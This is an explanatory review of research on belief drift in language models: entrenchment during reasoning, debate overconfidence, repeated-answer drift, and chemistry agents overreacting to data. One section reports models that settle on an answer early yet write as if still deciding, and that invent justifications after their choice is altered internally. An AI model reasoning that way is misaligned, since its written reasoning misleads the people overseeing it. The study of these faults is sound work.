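FanGraphs' odds tend to drift toward whichever team they already favor. Researchers have found a similar tendency in language models that reason in writing. It is harder to excuse there, because baseball odds change in response to events in the game, while a model working through a question gets no new evidence between paragraphs. Further thinking can justify a change of belief, but the justification is much weaker if the change is usually in the direction the model was already leaning.

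### The Martingale Score

Zhonghao He, Tianyi Qiu, Hirokazu Shirado and Maarten Sap measured this tendency in *Martingale Score*. They take the beliefs before and after each step of a model's reasoning and fit a line:

change in belief = constant + M × belief before the change + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which averages zero for a coherent reasoner. A score of 0.1 means that if one belief is 10 percentage points higher than another, its next change will be 1 point higher on average. If the slope stays at 0.1, two beliefs that start 20 points apart will be about 52 points apart after ten steps of reasoning.

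He and colleagues call a positive score belief entrenchment, but a positive slope alone does not mean that beliefs move away from 50%. If the constant is 0.02 and the slope M is 0.1, every belief rises, including a belief of 10%, which becomes less certain. A positive score means entrenchment only if beliefs near 50% do not tend to move either way. In that case, the average excess movement per step is −2M times the average squared distance from 50%. The beliefs then move too little for the uncertainty they lose, which is the opposite of what Augenblick and Rabin found in human forecasters.

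To obtain the beliefs, He and colleagues told each model to think step by step and leave an empty line between steps. They then gave the question and the list of steps to a judge, GPT-4o, which filled in a probability for each step. The list began with a blank entry for the judge's belief before it read any of the reasoning. They used a judge instead of asking the models for numbers because models' own confidence scores are often poorly calibrated, and because users also form their impressions from the text.

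They used three kinds of question:

- Forecasting questions came from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket and concerned events after the models' training data ended.
- Value questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions they hold strongly and invite counterarguments.
- Paper-review questions asked the model to decide whether an AI conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and the reviewers' arguments.

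The six models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models (R1 and V3) and two versions of Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick). In separate runs, each model received no special instruction, an instruction to consider that it might be wrong, or an instruction to argue only for its existing belief. Each used both chain of thought, in which one model reasons alone, and debate, in which two copies of it argue opposite sides. There were 108 settings in all, with more than 100 questions in each.

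### What the scores were

Of the 54 chain-of-thought settings, 51 had positive scores, and 48 of these were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce one or two such scores. The settings share questions, so their results are not independent, but the pattern is too consistent to be due to chance.

| Questions | Chain of thought: average score | Significantly positive | Debate: average score | Significantly positive |
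| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| Value questions | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

The 0.086 for paper review is an average of absolute values. Three of those scores were negative, and keeping the signs lowers the average to 0.057. All three came from models told to argue only for their existing belief, an instruction that He and colleagues intended to increase entrenchment. It did so in forecasting, where the average score was 0.062 with it, 0.031 with no instruction and 0.018 with the instruction to be self-critical. In paper review, it lowered the average to about zero. Perhaps when a model commits itself fully in its first paragraph, the judge's first rating is so extreme that later ratings can only move back toward the middle.

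The debate scores are much less precise than the chain-of-thought scores. A debate score of 0.094 on value questions was not significant, while a chain-of-thought score of 0.012 in forecasting was. The lack of significant results in forecasting debates therefore doesn't prove that debaters are coherent. There is no hint of entrenchment in those debates either, since 12 of the 18 scores were negative. He et al. conclude from a regression on all their data that debate reduces entrenchment, but in paper review the debate scores were higher than the chain-of-thought scores.

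Debaters' confidence can also drift in a way that the Martingale Score misses. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) had ten models debate policy questions and privately state their chance of winning after each of three speeches. Over 60 debates between different models, the average rose from 72.9% to 83.3%. Only one side can win, so the average over both sides should have been 50% throughout. When models debated copies of themselves after being told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. If every debater's confidence rises by the same amount, the constant in the regression absorbs the rise and the score stays at zero, but the average-drift test would detect it.

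All the models in both studies are now old. Of the six that He and colleagues tested, only DeepSeek R1 had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers. It averaged 0.051 on value questions, compared with 0.112 for the other five, so the problem may be smaller in later reasoning models than the overall averages suggest.

But some newer models still drift as they reason. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined numerical estimates in cases where a figure above some threshold would be good and cases where a figure below it would be good. A judge model listed every estimate in the reasoning, in order. In all the models, the first estimate was less biased than the final answer. For some, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the final answer was often more biased than the last estimate in the reasoning.

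### Whose belief the judge records

The Martingale Score depends on the judge as well as on the model. He et al. asked the judge, as an independent observer, for its own probability, so the belief path shows how a reader's belief changes while following the argument, rather than how the model's own belief changes.

GPT-4o's readings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models. With two human evaluators, who rated about 20 questions each, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.72. He and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that judge bias explains their results. Purely random errors cannot explain them either, because readout noise pushes the score down, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* points out.

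But these correlations are between levels of belief, while the score depends on small changes from one step to the next. Two judges can agree that one event is likely and another unlikely, yet disagree about which paragraph should have changed a reader's mind.

The judge also saw the whole list of steps at once. Its instructions were to rate each step using only that step and the earlier ones, but later steps may still have influenced its ratings. Suppose a coherent reasoner at 50% is about to move to 60% or 40%. A judge that has seen the next step might record 52% before the move to 60%, or 48% before the move to 40%. The score would then be positive even though the reasoner did nothing wrong. Agreement between judges doesn't rule this out, because they all saw the whole list. Showing each judge one step at a time would rule it out.

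If a coherent reader knew that models usually end up more confident than they begin, the reader would allow for this from the first paragraph, and their belief would not drift. A positive score therefore shows that the model's text becomes more one-sided in a way the judge does not predict.

### Models that begin cautiously

The model's belief may stay the same throughout, with the model only stating it too cautiously at first. Suppose a model is 80% sure of some claims and 20% sure of others, but begins every answer with a balanced survey of both sides. The judge reads this as 60% or 40%. Over ten steps, the model states its view more openly, and the judge's estimate reaches 80% or 20%. The estimate's distance from 50% has tripled. If it grew at a constant rate, it grew by about 11.6% per step, which gives a Martingale Score of about 0.116. That is higher than the average for value questions,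 even though the model's belief never changed.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, provide a way to check for this. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two models whose internal activity researchers can inspect, and tried to predict each model's final answer from the early part of its reasoning. They used three methods:

- A probe, which is a small program trained to read the model's internal activity, predicted the answer.
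- The model itself had to answer immediately, without finishing its reasoning.
- Another model read the reasoning so far and said which answer it pointed to, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the first two methods were highly accurate from the start, while the reader of the text caught up only later. The models had settled on an answer but were still writing as if they had not. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. For that model, the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

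Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar early commitment in models deciding whether to use a tool, such as a search engine. A probe could sometimes detect the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the internal activity that encoded the decision, the models changed their choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often contained justifications for the new choice.

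Cautious beginnings are therefore a plausible explanation when a model already has an answer, but a poor one when it has to work one out. Value questions probably belong to the first group, since a model can have a settled opinion on them without calculation, which would fit their high scores. Forecasting questions are harder to place. Neither study of internal activity tested value or forecasting questions, so the explanation remains uncertain.

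A tester could settle it by interrupting the model as it reasons about these same questions. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) describes a method of prompting the model for an answer after every reasoning step and recording the probability it gives to its final answer. For a coherence test, though, the tester should choose which answer to track in advance, because tracking the final answer would make even a coherent model's probabilities appear to drift upward.

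### Does the score predict accuracy?

A tester who doesn't know the outcomes would like to use the Martingale Score in place of accuracy. He et al. argue that this works, at least in forecasting. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

They treated each setting as one data point and compared its Brier score with the absolute value of its Martingale Score. Settings with larger absolute Martingale Scores tended to be less accurate. In chain-of-thought forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to one worse than 0.25. The relationship remained when they controlled for the kind of question, the way of reasoning, the model and the instruction.

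He et al. describe the link in forecasting as causal, but their comparison can't establish this because they never changed entrenchment while keeping everything else the same. The instruction to argue only for an existing belief raises the score in forecasting, but it also stops the model from considering contrary arguments, which could make its forecasts worse even without entrenchment. Controlling for the average effect of each instruction doesn't remove every such difference between settings. The comparison also uses the scores' absolute values, which may mostly reflect noise in the forecasting debates, since none of those debates had a score significantly different from zero.

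Simple arithmetic is another reason why drift sometimes goes with poor accuracy and sometimes with good. For example, a model might move from 60% to 80% confidence on a group of claims.

| Share of the claims that are true | Brier score at 60% | Brier score at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The drift is the same in both rows. It does harm if the model had no good reason for more confidence, and it helps if the first statement was too cautious. Predictable drift proves that some of the beliefs are miscalibrated, but they may be the early ones. In He and colleagues' data, reasoning tended slightly to bring beliefs closer to the truth, which suggests that at least some of the movement was useful.

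They also acknowledge that they did not show a link between the score and accuracy in paper review. They attribute this to noise in acceptance decisions, which is plausible because separate committees often disagree about the same paper. Still, forecasting is then the only domain that supports using the score as a substitute for accuracy, and the models hardly did better than guessing there.

### Answering the same question repeatedly

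The other way to test a model without giving it new evidence is to add its own answer to its context and have it answer again. This test needs no judge if the tester reads the probabilities directly from the model. It also rules out thinking as an explanation for any change, because the model writes nothing between answers.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a clinical trial with 100 patients. Halfway through, a company shows a model the first 50 results and asks it to make up the other 50, one at a time. The invented results add no information about the drug, so the model's prediction for patient 100 should, on average, be the same as its prediction for patient 51.

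The prediction can still change in each run, as long as the changes average out across runs. Suppose a coherent model starts by considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely, then sees 30 heads in 50 tosses. It gives the next toss a 31/52 chance of heads, or 59.6%. If it then invents a head and treats it as a real toss, its prediction rises to 32/53, or 60.4%. If it invents a tail, the prediction falls to 31/53, or 58.5%. It invents heads 59.6% of the time, so its average prediction across runs is still 59.6%.

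Falck and colleagues tested several models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families, up to GPT-4, and compared them with a coherent statistical model.

- With 50 coin tosses to learn from, most models passed when they invented 25 more. When they invented 100, failures were more frequent.
- With 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main experiment.
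- With short texts about 80 patients who had or lacked a symptom and a disease, both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, departed from coherent predictions.

They called the fault "introspective hallucination", because a model that changes its average prediction by questioning itself is creating knowledge from nothing. Longer runs give a model more chances to go wrong. If it has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each answer, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 answers and a 63% chance within 100.

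GPT-4 did worse on the coin tosses than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest version of GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest this may be because the newer models were trained to follow instructions. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are several generations old and people rarely use them to invent coin tosses.

### Early drift and how to reduce it

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked small open models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to write a long list of answers to the same question (100 answers for Llama). They instructed the model to draw each answer at random from its own beliefs and to ignore its earlier answers. At each point in the list, they read the exact probability the model gave each option.

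Kim and colleagues give an example with Llama in which the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They compare this to the warm-up period of a simulation. They tentatively suggest that a list of past answers gives the model information about how varied its answers are, and that this information stabilizes its predictions once the list is long enough. They also note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

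They found two ways to reduce the drift. One is to start the list with seed answers, which they get by asking the model the question the normal way, in a separate query for each answer. The other is to train the model toward the martingale property, which takes three steps.

1. Have the model produce many lists of answers to a question.
2. Average its predictions at an early position and at a later one, within the first six answers.
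3. Adjust the model so that its early average moves toward the later one, which stays fixed as the target.

Kim and colleagues prove that if this training brings the early and later predictions close enough together, any remaining predictable drift must be small. The training covers only the first few answers, where most of the drift occurs. Both methods reduced the drift, and combining them reduced it most.

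The effect on answer quality was less straightforward. The table shows Llama's results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 12.7 points |
| Repeated answers, one seed | 74.0% | 15.2 points |
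| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 19.7 points |
| Trained model, one seed | 78.0% | 11.4 points |
| Trained model, five seeds | 77.0% | 6.7 points |
| Asking once in the normal way | 78.0% | 10.7 points |

Kim and colleagues regard the belief a model settles on as its true belief. The first row makes this hard to accept. The accuracy there comes from the long list, most of which the model wrote after the drift had stopped, and it is 28 points lower than when the model answers once. The model had settled on much worse answers. Seeds helped by returning it to the answers it would have given anyway.

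Coherence and calibration did not always improve together. Using five seeds made Llama's predictions on CommonsenseQA steadier but raised its calibration error from 12.7 to 19.7 points. OLMo-3-7B's calibration error on a shortened version of the MMLU exam was 9 points with neither seeds nor training and 30 points with both.

These results also bear on the claim that entrenchment harms accuracy. Training directly reduced the drift, which He and colleagues did not do, yet the trained Llama model was about as accurate as the original model answering once. This doesn't refute the claim, because the two studies measure different kinds of drift, but it is a reason not to expect coherence training alone to improve accuracy much. A model can meet the training target by making its first answers as wrong as its later ones.

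### When a model's own answer counts as evidence

A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, including text it wrote itself. An early guess can therefore influence later answers much as a fact from the user would. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models were more confident when they reasoned before answering, even when their answer was wrong, and suggested this dependence on earlier text as a cause. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) separated two effects of a model's prior belief, which can shape both the reasoning the model writes and the conclusion it draws from that reasoning.

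Drift in the repeated-answer test shows that a model's own output changes its average belief, which would never happen in a coherent model. But a model can treat its output as evidence without drifting. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% probability and option B 40%, picks one at random with those probabilities, and then becomes certain that its pick was right. It ends at 100% for A in 60% of runs and at 0% in the other 40%, so its average belief is still 60% and it passes the average-drift test. Its average movement and its uncertainty reduction are both 0.24, so it also passes the excess-movement test.

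The coin-tossing model that counts its invented tosses as real ones does the same thing more slowly. Its belief moves away from the starting point in each run, but the average over many runs does not change. The model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate, so it is miscalibrated, but only checking its beliefs against outcomes would show this.

A tester who doesn't know the outcomes can still check whether a model changes its beliefs without new evidence by planting answers. Half the runs could begin with a list of answers that favors A and half with a list that favors B, regardless of what the model believes. If the tester states in the prompt that the answers were chosen at random, they contain no information, and any difference between the two groups measures how much the model is swayed by text that looks like its own earlier work.

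The simplest protection is to keep a model from seeing its earlier answers. Madden (2025) recommends that social scientists who use models in place of survey respondents draw each answer independently (*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*). The same precaution applies to anyone who repeatedly asks an AI agent for its beliefs. If each report stays in the agent's context, its beliefs may drift because of the questions, and the tester could mistake this for a fault in how the agent handles the task.

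## Agents that choose chemistry experiments

A model can argue itself into greater confidence without learning anything new, but an agent that runs experiments also receives results and must decide how much each one should change its beliefs. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (September 2026), Mattias Akke and colleagues tested such agents with both the excess-movement test and the Martingale Score. The agents chose chemistry and biology experiments, saw the results and chose again. Their beliefs changed too much in response to new data, the opposite of entrenchment.

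### Ten rounds of experiments

In each task, the agent looked for the best combination of several components. One task was to improve a reaction that uses palladium to join two molecules. The agent chose a base, a solvent, a temperature, a concentration and a ligand, which is a molecule that binds to the palladium and affects how well it works. Earlier researchers had measured all 1,728 combinations, so Akke and colleagues could look up each result in a table. The agent picked five combinations per round for ten rounds, and saw the results of each round before picking again.

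The seven datasets covered two reactions, two proteins, short peptides, solar-cell molecules and metal catalysts. The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. To separate chemical knowledge from the ability to learn from results, Akke and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt:

- The default version described the task and gave the real names and properties of the components.
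- The alias version kept the properties but used labels such as "ligand4". Amino acids kept their real names, because models could easily recognize them from any description.
- The blind version did not mention chemistry. The 12 ligands, for example, became 12 vehicles, including a coupe and a pickup.

In an eighth dataset, on crystals called perovskites, every model that saw the real names consistently proposed one of the three best of 192 candidates in its first batch. The models stopped doing this when the names were hidden, so they had probably memorized the answers, and Akke and colleagues dropped the dataset from the main results.

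### Beliefs from reasoning and from choices

A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read the agent's reasoning one round at a time. For each component, it divided 100% among the options according to how likely the agent seemed to think each was to be the best. The judge did not see later rounds, so unlike the judge in *Martingale Score*, it could not anticipate the agent's next change of mind. But it recorded beliefs only about individual options, so it could not record a belief that a temperature works well with one ligand and badly with another.

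Akke and colleagues left the metal-catalyst dataset out of the belief analysis. Its candidates were mixtures of up to four metals, with proportions set in steps of 10%, and the agents' hypotheses about them were too broad for the judge to measure with confidence. Six datasets, five models, three prompts and 15 repeats gave 1,350 campaigns of ten rounds each. The judge extracted 673,702 beliefs from these campaigns.

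Models do not always write down what they believe, so Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the agents' choices:

belief in an option = (times chosen in this batch + 1) / (batch size + number of options)

If three of five combinations use the same one of 12 possible ligands, that ligand gets 4/17, or about 24%. A ligand the agent did not choose gets 1/17, or about 6%.

The two measures had a correlation of 0.76. This may be partly because the judge could see the agent's final choices in the reasoning. The judge did not simply copy them, since in 35% of batches the agent did not choose an option that the judge had given the highest probability. People's choices do not always match their stated beliefs either. In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli had participants choose among four boxes and report how likely each was to win. Participants chose the box they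 reported as most likely to win only about 68% of the time.

Neither measure shows what the model represents internally. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' internal beliefs with their stated beliefs in games with hidden information. In early rounds, updates to the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than updates to the stated ones, though updating got worse as the games went on. The study measured closeness by correlation, which ignores the overall size of the updates, so a model that always changed its beliefs twice as much as it should would still get a perfect score.

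Akke and colleagues also compared the stated beliefs with the truth. They counted an option as good if its average result was in the top third, and found a calibration error of about 29 percentage points. They took this as a sign that the model or the judge was overconfident, but most of the error arises because the beliefs were about which single option is best, while the truth was measured by whether an option is in the top third. The beliefs must add up to 100% for each component, so they average about 8% across these six datasets. Since a third of the options count as good, the difference between these two rates alone produces an error of about 25 points.

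### How noise imitates overreaction

Readout noise biases both tests in the same direction. Suppose an agent learns nothing and believes a claim at 40% throughout, but the judge's reading is randomly 5 points too high or too low each time. Two successive readings then differ by 10 points half the time, so the average movement (squared change) is 0.005 per step, even though the agent's uncertainty did not fall.

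In general, each recorded change contains two errors:

recorded change = true change + new error − old error

If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², they add 2σ² to the average movement per step, because movement is the squared change. They also lower the recorded uncertainty by σ² on average at both the start and the end of the step, so the average reduction in uncertainty stays the same. The average excess movement is therefore too high by 2σ² per step.

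The Martingale Score goes wrong because an unusually high reading probably contains an upward error. In the example, a reading of 45% falls to 40% on average, while a reading of 35% rises to 40%. This looks like a tendency to abandon the current belief. For a coherent agent, the expected score in a large sample is

−σ² / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the agent's true beliefs. If those beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors one of 5 points, the score is about −0.06. The same noise can hide entrenchment. An agent with a true score of 0.05 would get about −0.01 and look like a slight overreactor.

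Augenblick and Rabin had derived the effect on excess movement, but used it only to judge how much noise would be needed to explain their results. Akke and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.8 found the bias in both methods during a search for bugs, although its proposed fix did not remove all of it.

### The two corrections

The correction to the Martingale Score uses the report before the current one as an instrument:

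corrected score = Cov(next change, previous report) / Cov(current report, previous report)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. The next change contains the errors in the current and next reports but not the error in the previous one, so independent errors no longer create a false relationship. For a coherent agent, the numerator is zero because the previous report was already known and cannot predict the change.

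To correct excess movement for noise in the agent's reports, Akke and colleagues estimate the noise from pairs of consecutive changes in reported belief. Both changes in a pair include the same noisy report, so for a coherent agent their product averages −σ², where σ² is the noise variance. Multiplying the product by −2 therefore gives an average of 2σ², which is exactly the false excess. They average this estimate over many steps and subtract it from the measured excess. If the estimate is negative, they subtract nothing, so the correction never raises the excess.

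They checked both corrections on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly. It searched for a hidden combination and learned from each experiment roughly how many components it had right. They then added noise to its reports, matching the level estimated for the real agents. The table shows the averages over 300 simulated campaigns.

| Test | Value for a coherent agent | Before correction | After correction |
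| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Martingale Score | 0 | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Excess movement per step | 0 | 0.024 | −0.001 |

Without the corrections, both tests would have strongly indicated that this agent overreacts, but after correction neither result differed significantly from zero. The corrections also worked when many beliefs were close to 0% or 100%, where errors cannot be fully random because reports must stay within those limits.

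### When the corrections remove a real fault

The simulation shows that a coherent agent can pass the test with the corrections, but not that the corrected test still detects incoherent agents, some of which also pass.

If an agent's belief really alternates between 40% and 60%, its movement is 0.04 per step and its uncertainty never falls, so its excess movement is 0.04. Each change reverses the one before, so the noise estimate is 0.08. Subtracting this leaves an excess of −0.04, so the erratic agent appears to change its mind too little.

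A more realistic case is the agent with extreme base-rate neglect, which considers only its latest check and always reports 75% or 25%. Its excess movement is about 0.094 per step, but the correction subtracts exactly that amount, and its corrected Martingale Score is also zero. The agent still passes both tests because its reports look just like noisy measurements of a steady belief.

The corrections may therefore remove some variation that is in the belief itself. In one of their experiments, Wolff and Folli asked participants for the same probabilities again after seven seconds, with no new information, and often got different answers. They explain this with a model in which people draw a belief at random from a range each time they need one, rather than holding one exact probability. Augenblick and Rabin argue that if a person's beliefs really fluctuate at random, it may be right to conclude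 that the person is not Bayesian.

For an agent that spends money on experiments, it matters whether the judge is misreading the agent's reasoning or the agent's belief is fluctuating. A misreading doesn't affect the agent's choices, but an agent whose belief fluctuates may order different experiments from one hour to the next based on the same data. A tester could separate the two by having the judge read the same reasoning several times and by running the agent several times on the same results.

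The corrections can also remove too little noise. They assume that errors are independent from one round to the next, but a judge may misread an argument the same way each time it comes up. If half of each error carried over to the next round, the correction would remove only half of the false excess, and a coherent agent would still appear to overreact. The simulation could not reveal this problem because it generated independent errors.

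### Overreaction in every round

After the corrections, the real agents had positive excess movement and a negative Martingale Score at every step and with every version of the prompt. Akke and colleagues found similar overreaction in all five models and all six datasets. Beliefs inferred from the agents' choices gave the same result, which makes it less likely that the agents overreacted only in what they wrote.

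The first update, when the agents saw their first results, had about three times as much movement as the average later one. Movement is the sum of squared changes, so the typical change was about 1.7 times as large. The first results may be the most informative, in which case a coherent agent's beliefs would also move most at that point. A large first update is therefore not a fault in itself, but the excess movement still needs explaining.

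As in the wage survey, a wrong starting belief could produce this even if the agents interpreted their first results correctly. For example, an agent might start out 60% sure that its favorite ligand is the best when such favorites are best only 20% of the time.

GPT-5.4 seems to have started with a belief like this in the palladium task. The best ligand was the obscure CgMe-PPh, while X-Phos is famous for reactions of this kind. Akke and colleagues found 2,600 Google Scholar results for X-Phos with palladium and 13 for CgMe-PPh.

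| Share of GPT-5.4's selections | Default prompt | Blind prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-Phos | 63.3% | 12.3% |
| CgMe-PPh, the best ligand | 5.6% | 48.5% |

Something similar happened with TrpB, a protein that helps make the amino acid tryptophan. When the prompt named the protein, tryptophan's share of the models' first batch rose from 4.8% to 6.5%, even though tryptophan is rare in the best versions of TrpB. Over all ten rounds, the difference was no longer significant, so the models had partly corrected their first guess from the results.

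The blind prompt might seem to rule this explanation out, because a model has no reason to expect a coupe to beat a pickup. In fact it makes the explanation more likely for the first update. When there are several options, the excess movement of one step is

2 × the sum of p(p − p') over all the options

where p is the current belief in an option and p' is the next one. If all the options start with the same probability, this is zero whatever the agent does next, because the changes must add up to zero. The positive excess at the first update therefore means that the recorded starting beliefs were uneven. Akke and colleagues shuffled the invented names between campaigns, so no name deserved a higher probability than another.

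The judge may have created some of this unevenness. The agent had to try something first, and the judge could have mistaken its reasons for starting with the coupe for a belief that the coupe was best. Inferring beliefs from the agent's choices has the same problem, because the formula gives every option in the first batch a higher probability. In either case, coherent beliefs would tend to move back toward equal probabilities once results arrived, and the test would count that movement as excess.

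The corrected Martingale Score can't be computed for the first update, because it requires a report from before the current one. So the first jump is weak evidence that the agents overreact to data.

The later updates are better evidence, though a wrong starting belief can affect them too if each batch of results only partly corrects it. A tester could check for this by using the blind prompt and asking the agent for its beliefs before it chooses anything. If the agent then gave every option the same probability, its starting belief would be right, and any excess in later rounds would have to come from how it handled the results.

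### What the agents may be reacting to

Akke and colleagues attribute the overreaction to "context-stickiness", a tendency to rely on the experiments already listed in the prompt. Exploration was the stated goal in 92% of the agents' reasoning traces, but the agents kept choosing combinations close to ones they had already tried. Telling them to consider every candidate made little difference.

A more drastic change did help. Akke and colleagues gave some agents a statistical tool that could learn from all the results, and hid the list of past experiments from the prompt. These agents explored untested areas about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each experiment using a random draw from its beliefs. This shows that the list affects what agents choose, but the comparison measured choices and performance, so it doesn't show that the agents' beliefs became more coherent.

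An earlier finding seems to conflict with overreaction. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues reported that language models did no worse at such tasks when the real results were shuffled, which suggests that the models ignored the results. Akke and colleagues reply that shuffling leaves the same experiments on the list, so a model that mainly stays close to the list would behave much as before. If so, the agents may be reacting partly to which experiments they have seen and only partly to how well those worked. The belief tests cannot separate these two influences because they use only the beliefs.

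### How entrenchment and overreaction can both occur

He and colleagues found that models become entrenched as they reason, and Akke and colleagues found that models overreact to data. The two results concern different steps. He and colleagues compared beliefs between paragraphs of reasoning and say they did not study how models respond to outside evidence. Akke and colleagues recorded one belief per round, after the agent had seen new results and finished reasoning about them.

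A single fault could cause both results. The agents saw the full list of past results in every round, so they could work out their beliefs from scratch each time. Suppose an agent reads the list correctly but then exaggerates its conclusion by squaring the odds. The next result is right 75% of the time.

| | Belief that the results support | Belief after reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the next result | 60% | 69% |
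| If the result favors the claim (55% chance) | 82% | 95% |
| If the result goes against it (45% chance) | 33% | 20% |

Within each round, the belief moves away from 50%, which is entrenchment. From one round to the next, the recorded belief falls from 69% to an average of 61%, which is overreaction. On average, a new result removes some of the confidence that the reasoning added. In Augenblick and Rabin's model of biases, this agent is identical to one that starts at 50% and counts every piece of evidence twice.

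Neither study tested this explanation. A tester could record the agent's belief when it first sees the results and again when it finishes reasoning. The same arithmetic applies if the agent is coherent but the judge exaggerates the agent's confidence. The noise corrections would not remove that error, because it always goes in the same direction. Agreement between judges would not rule it out either, since they might all exaggerate.

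*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that a single model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. The study tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and could ask a model for its confidence without letting it remember its first answer, which is impossible with people. The models were more confident in an answer when they knew they had chosen it, and resisted changing it. But they gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, compared with advice that agreed with it. An agent like this would defend its preferred ligand while reasoning but give it up too quickly after a bad result.

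Akke and colleagues conclude that their results rule out entrenchment. The results do rule it out for the average change between rounds, but agents can still cling to prior beliefs in ways these tests miss. In 20% of its default campaigns on the palladium task, GPT-5.4 never mentioned CgMe-PPh. If its belief in that ligand starts near zero and stays there, the ligand adds almost nothing to movement or uncertainty, so the tests do not detect that the agent failed to consider the best option.

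## Models that revise forecasts as evidence arrives

The tests suggested that the chemistry agents overreacted, but nobody knew what a coherent agent would have believed after each batch of results. Other researchers have given language models evidence with a reference answer, either from an exact calculation or from human forecasters. These researchers measured how far the models were from that answer but did not measure excess movement or drift, so we can only infer what the outcome-free tests would have found from the faults the researchers describe.

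### Coin tosses with an exact answer

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model saw 100 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, one per turn, and predicted the next toss each time. For an observer who starts out considering every bias equally likely, the correct probability of heads is

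(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

The models usually revised their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved toward 0% or 100% when the correct probability was far from either.

The martingale tests apply here even though they normally require predictions about a single event and each of these predictions concerns a different toss. At any given time, a coherent observer gives every future toss the same probability of heads, so the predictions can be treated as a belief path about one toss in the distant future.

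The larger models' fault would probably produce positive excess movement and a negative Martingale Score. Suppose a model exaggerates each correct answer by squaring its odds. After a first head, its forecast is 80% when the correct answer is 67%. If the second toss is heads, which happens two thirds of the time, the forecast rises to 90%. Otherwise it returns to 50%. The average next forecast is therefore 77%, so a tester could predict an average fall of about 3 points. Over the two tosses, the model's normalized excess movement is 1.19.

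The tests would catch this error only while the belief is still changing. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time and a model settles at 95%, only the results of later tosses would expose the error.

The smaller models underreact to evidence, which should produce negative excess movement and a positive Martingale Score. This would be hard to detect because their beliefs stay close to 50%, where the excess-movement test gives changes almost no weight.

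### How a perfect observer can fail

This benchmark is unsuitable for the tests as it stands. Samanta and colleagues used only coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, but their reference observer allows for every possible bias. After an early run of heads, the observer therefore infers a very biased coin too often and later has to revise its estimate to a less extreme one.

The formula gives the size of this effect. The figures below are averages over 100 tosses for the reference observer, which starts at 50%.

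| Coin | Average movement | Average uncertainty reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% heads | 0.103 | 0.002 |
| 25% or 75% heads | 0.087 | 0.062 |
| All three coins together | 0.092 | 0.042 |

The ratio for all three coins is about 2.2, so the test would find more than twice the expected movement in an observer that follows Bayes' rule exactly. If the tester drew the coins evenly from all possible biases, the ratio would be 1. An experimenter can therefore easily create apparent overreaction through the choice of cases. This problem does not affect Samanta and colleagues' results, because they compared each prediction with the reference observer's prediction for the same tosses.

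They also ran a check that needs no reference answer, showing the models the same tosses in a single prompt instead of one per turn. The smaller models' predictions differed visibly between the two formats. The evidence was identical, so at least one of the two sets of predictions had to be wrong.

### Beliefs that do not fit together

In another task, a model saw 50 film ratings from one user. It had to identify which of four types the user belonged to and predict the user's rating of another film. The prompt described each type by its average rating for each film but hid the films' titles and genres.

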